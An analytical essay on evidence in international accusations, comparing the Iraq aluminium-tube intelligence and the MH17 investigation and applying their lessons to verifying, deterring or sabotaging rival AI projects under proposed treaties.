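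In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies decided by majority vote that the tubes were for centrifuges, as the CIA had argued. The State Department dissented, as did the Energy Department, which was responsible for America's centrifuge development. An official commission later found that most of the agencies had "erroneously concluded" that the tubes were for centrifuges, according to OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005).

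### Why public criticism did not stop the war

People outside the government could have learned of these doubts before the invasion. Albright's institute published its first criticism in September 2002, and the press covered it. The Washington Post (2003) reported in January that inspectors were increasingly confident the tubes had nothing to do with enrichment. On March 7, less than two weeks before the United States invaded, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that the tubes were not likely to be for centrifuges. IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* also reports that inspectors followed up satellite images of buildings that Iraq had built or repaired since 1998 and found no sign of nuclear activity in any of them.

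Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, gives five reasons why the criticism failed. The Bush administration changed the question from whether the United States could contain Iraq to whether it could deter Saddam Hussein from attacking Americans. The administration also controlled which intelligence reached the public. The presidency gave the administration's claims an authority that outside experts could not match, however good their analysis. The press, independent experts and the opposition did too little to check those claims. Finally, the attacks of September 11, 2001 had made people less skeptical. In one prewar poll, 69 percent of Americans believed that Iraq already had nuclear weapons, which even the administration did not claim.

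Secrecy also made the claim seem better supported than it was. Some people suspected that the CIA had better evidence it could not reveal, until the British government acknowledged in a dossier that there was "no definitive intelligence evidence" of a nuclear purpose. Experts inside the American government were afraid to speak. One telephoned Albright anonymously and told him that officials could release whatever they liked, "and they expect us to be silent." When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the Security Council in February 2003, he attributed the rocket explanation to "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves," which made the American dissenters sound like Saddam's allies.

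The criticism had some effect abroad. Kaufmann notes that the administration persuaded most Americans but not many foreigners, and the Security Council never authorized the war. The United States therefore lacked legal cover and some allies, but it was powerful enough to go to war without them.

### The launcher that shot down MH17

Open evidence helped the accusers much more after a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on July 17, 2014, killing 298 people. Ukraine and the United States blamed Russian-backed separatists. Photographs and videos online showed a Buk missile launcher moving through separatist territory, and *MH17 The Open Source Evidence* (2015), by the open-source investigators at Bellingcat, gathered much of this material. Bellingcat was also ahead of the official investigators in identifying the Russian brigade that had supplied the launcher,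 according to RFE/RL.

The investigators treated such images as leads. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation into the main scenario* (2020) describes how they checked a picture of the launcher on a truck, published by *Paris Match*. A telephone number on the truck led them to its owner. Separatist fighters had seized his company nine days before the crash, and he had a receipt from them. The investigators later obtained the video the picture came from. They checked its location against Google Street View and asked a meteorologist to estimate the time from the shadows. They also compared the launcher's route with intercepted calls, phone location data and witness statements. The examining magistrate rejected part of one witness's account because phone records put the witness somewhere else.

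In 2018, Russia claimed that the video was forged, arguing that lines that should have been parallel did not meet at a single vanishing point. Dutch forensic experts replied that the method works only on lines known to be parallel, and that a launcher tilted on a trailer does not provide such lines. When several of them tried the analysis independently, they got different vanishing points.

In 2022 The Hague District Court convicted three men of murder over the downing of flight MH17 and acquitted a fourth. Its *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) addresses the objection that much of the evidence came from Ukraine's security service, a party to the conflict. The judges were satisfied because the prosecutors had identified that material and verified it. The following year, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17* (2023), investigators reported "strong indications"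 that Russia's president had decided to supply the missile launcher, but found the evidence not concrete enough for new prosecutions.

Secret intelligence still played a part alongside the public images. The United States never released the satellite data that it said showed the launch, but it gave the investigators a memorandum and let a Dutch prosecutor see the classified material behind it, much as Carnegie and Carson would recommend. European Union governments also acted before the verdict, agreeing within two weeks of the crash to impose broad economic sanctions on Russia over its actions in Ukraine generally.

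In the Dutch case, the accusers had to reconstruct a past event that many people had seen parts of. In the Iraqi case, they had to show what Iraq intended to do with tubes that everyone agreed existed. An accusation against an AI project would usually be closer to the Iraqi case.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI system powerful enough to dominate it. Nor would it let a rival build one that might escape control. Each power would therefore threaten to disable the other's project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with espionage, then might secretly degrade a rival's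 training run or openly hack the cooling system. It could also bomb the data center, though the three think this would probably be unnecessary. (Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers a year later were part of a war and had no such purpose.)

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would make some coercive actions lawful among its members. Given credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, members could take "protective actions" ranging from imposing sanctions to destroying hardware.

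The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr are among those who have criticized the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice. Deterrence by sabotage punishes preparations, which a rival first has to find and interpret, so a misreading could start a conflict. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. A state might miss a breakthrough that needed little new hardware, or attack a harmless project.

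*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of this objection. It argues that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they need not rely only on spies to decide whether an attack is justified. AI systems might inspect a rival's code and report only whether the project complied. The paper also recommends building data centers away from cities to limit the harm from an attack. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence as the best option and argued that rivals could learn enough, partly through espionage, for the threat to work.

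They may be right while AI companies remain easy to spy on. But the original paper also recommends that developers protect their models better against theft. Rivals would find it harder to watch a company that succeeded, and might then assume the worst.

### What an accuser would have to prove

Before acting against an AI project, a government would need to establish at least four things.

| Claim | What public evidence can show | What it leaves open |
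|---|---|---|
| The site exists | Satellite images and permits can establish this for most large sites | Small, underground or disguised sites |
| It holds enough chips | Cooling equipment gives a range for power, and trade records suggest which chips the owner could buy | The actual chips, and whether the halls are full |
| It is training a forbidden model | Very little, unless someone leaks documents or the developer announces it | Nearly everything |
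| The accused state or company controls it | Registries, contracts and loan documents may name the owner | Hidden owners, and customers who rent the chips remotely |

Doubts about these claims compound. Suppose an analyst is 95 percent sure that a building is a data center. If it is, there is an 80 percent chance that it holds enough chips. If it does, there is a 50 percent chance that they are training a forbidden model, and if they are, a 70 percent chance that the accused government is in charge. The chance that the whole accusation is true is then

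0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70 ≈ 27%

The satellite image would still look impressive in a presentation to the Security Council, because it supports the first claim so well.

Inspectors would need access to close the gap on training. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would be more likely to work out what chips are doing from power measurements if they could also see the code temporarily and learn what permitted work looks like. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run in a data center that both sides trusted.

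A treaty could instead shift the burden of proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, and that others could presume from a refusal that the state was hiding something worse. The first idea is sound, because anyone can see when a state refuses to let inspectors in. The presumption is riskier. Iraq had no forbidden weapons in 2002, but its obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s made it easier to believe that it still did.

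### How certain is certain enough

The proof a government needs should depend on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that a project is a real violation, F the harm of acting against an innocent project, and M the harm that action would prevent if the project is guilty. Acting does more good than harm on average if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

If M is 10, a temporary ban on chip sales with an F of 2 is justified once p exceeds about 17 percent. An air strike with an F of 40 requires a p above 80 percent. The lower threshold favors measures that a government can reverse, such as delaying an export license while it investigates.

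The formula becomes dangerous when someone claims that M is enormous. If M is 1,000, the air strike needs a probability of only about 4 percent. A person who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone might set M so much higher that almost any suspicion would justify a strike. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, made this kind of argument about the tubes in 2002: "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud."

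This reasoning has two problems. M counts only harm that the strike would prevent, and bombing a data center achieves little if its owner has already copied the model elsewhere. F must include the risk of retaliation, which could also be catastrophic between nuclear-armed states.

Courts have demanded more than suspicion. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s. One of the attacks followed a mine explosion that damaged a US warship. The Americans had found mines nearby with serial numbers matching other Iranian mines, but the court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive." Few accusations about an AI project would come with evidence that specific.

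Governments could also change how they reach a decision. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that uses its monitoring technology. Judging by the tubes case, those parties should see the dissenting opinions and a comparison with the most plausible innocent explanation, which for a suspected AI site might be that it is a cryptocurrency mine.

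### Whether open evidence displaces espionage

Public evidence most clearly helps people without spy satellites. A small country voting on sanctions can buy its own picture of a data center and consult its own engineers, but it cannot check an intercepted phone call. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says national intelligence has the disadvantage of being harder for third parties to verify. Citizens also benefit from public evidence, as when journalists used images of the bombed school in Minab to challenge President Trump's denial. A government that expects such checks may be more careful about what it claims.

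Public findings might also make some spying unnecessary, but there is little sign that states have spied less as public information has improved. US intelligence spending rose from about $68 billion in the 2014 fiscal year to about $106 billion in 2024, an increase of nearly a fifth after inflation, while commercial satellite images became far more plentiful. Spending might have risen even faster without those images, so the increase doesn't rule out that they replaced some spying.

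Public discovery of a data center may also lead to more spying on it. Once an intelligence agency knows where the site is, it has more reason to recruit a technician or hack the network to learn what is running there. An open database would spare the agency the search and free resources for infiltration. Inspections might reduce the need to infiltrate, if both governments accepted them.

Public evidence can make coercion politically easier, whether or not the evidence is accurate. Leaders who can show a photograph don't have to ask voters or allies to trust secret intelligence, and they may get support for a strike they could not otherwise have justified. Public evidence can also force leaders to act. If an analyst publishes a picture of a suspicious building, legislators may demand a response within days, even though most such alarms could be false.

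Officials may know that an alarm is false but be unable to prove it publicly. For example, a CIA agent might have been inside the suspected site and seen only Bitcoin-mining machines. Publishing that would endanger the agent, so the best evidence against the public accusation would stay secret. A confidential international body could help by announcing that it had seen evidence clearing the site, but only if the CIA was willing to share that evidence and people trusted the body.
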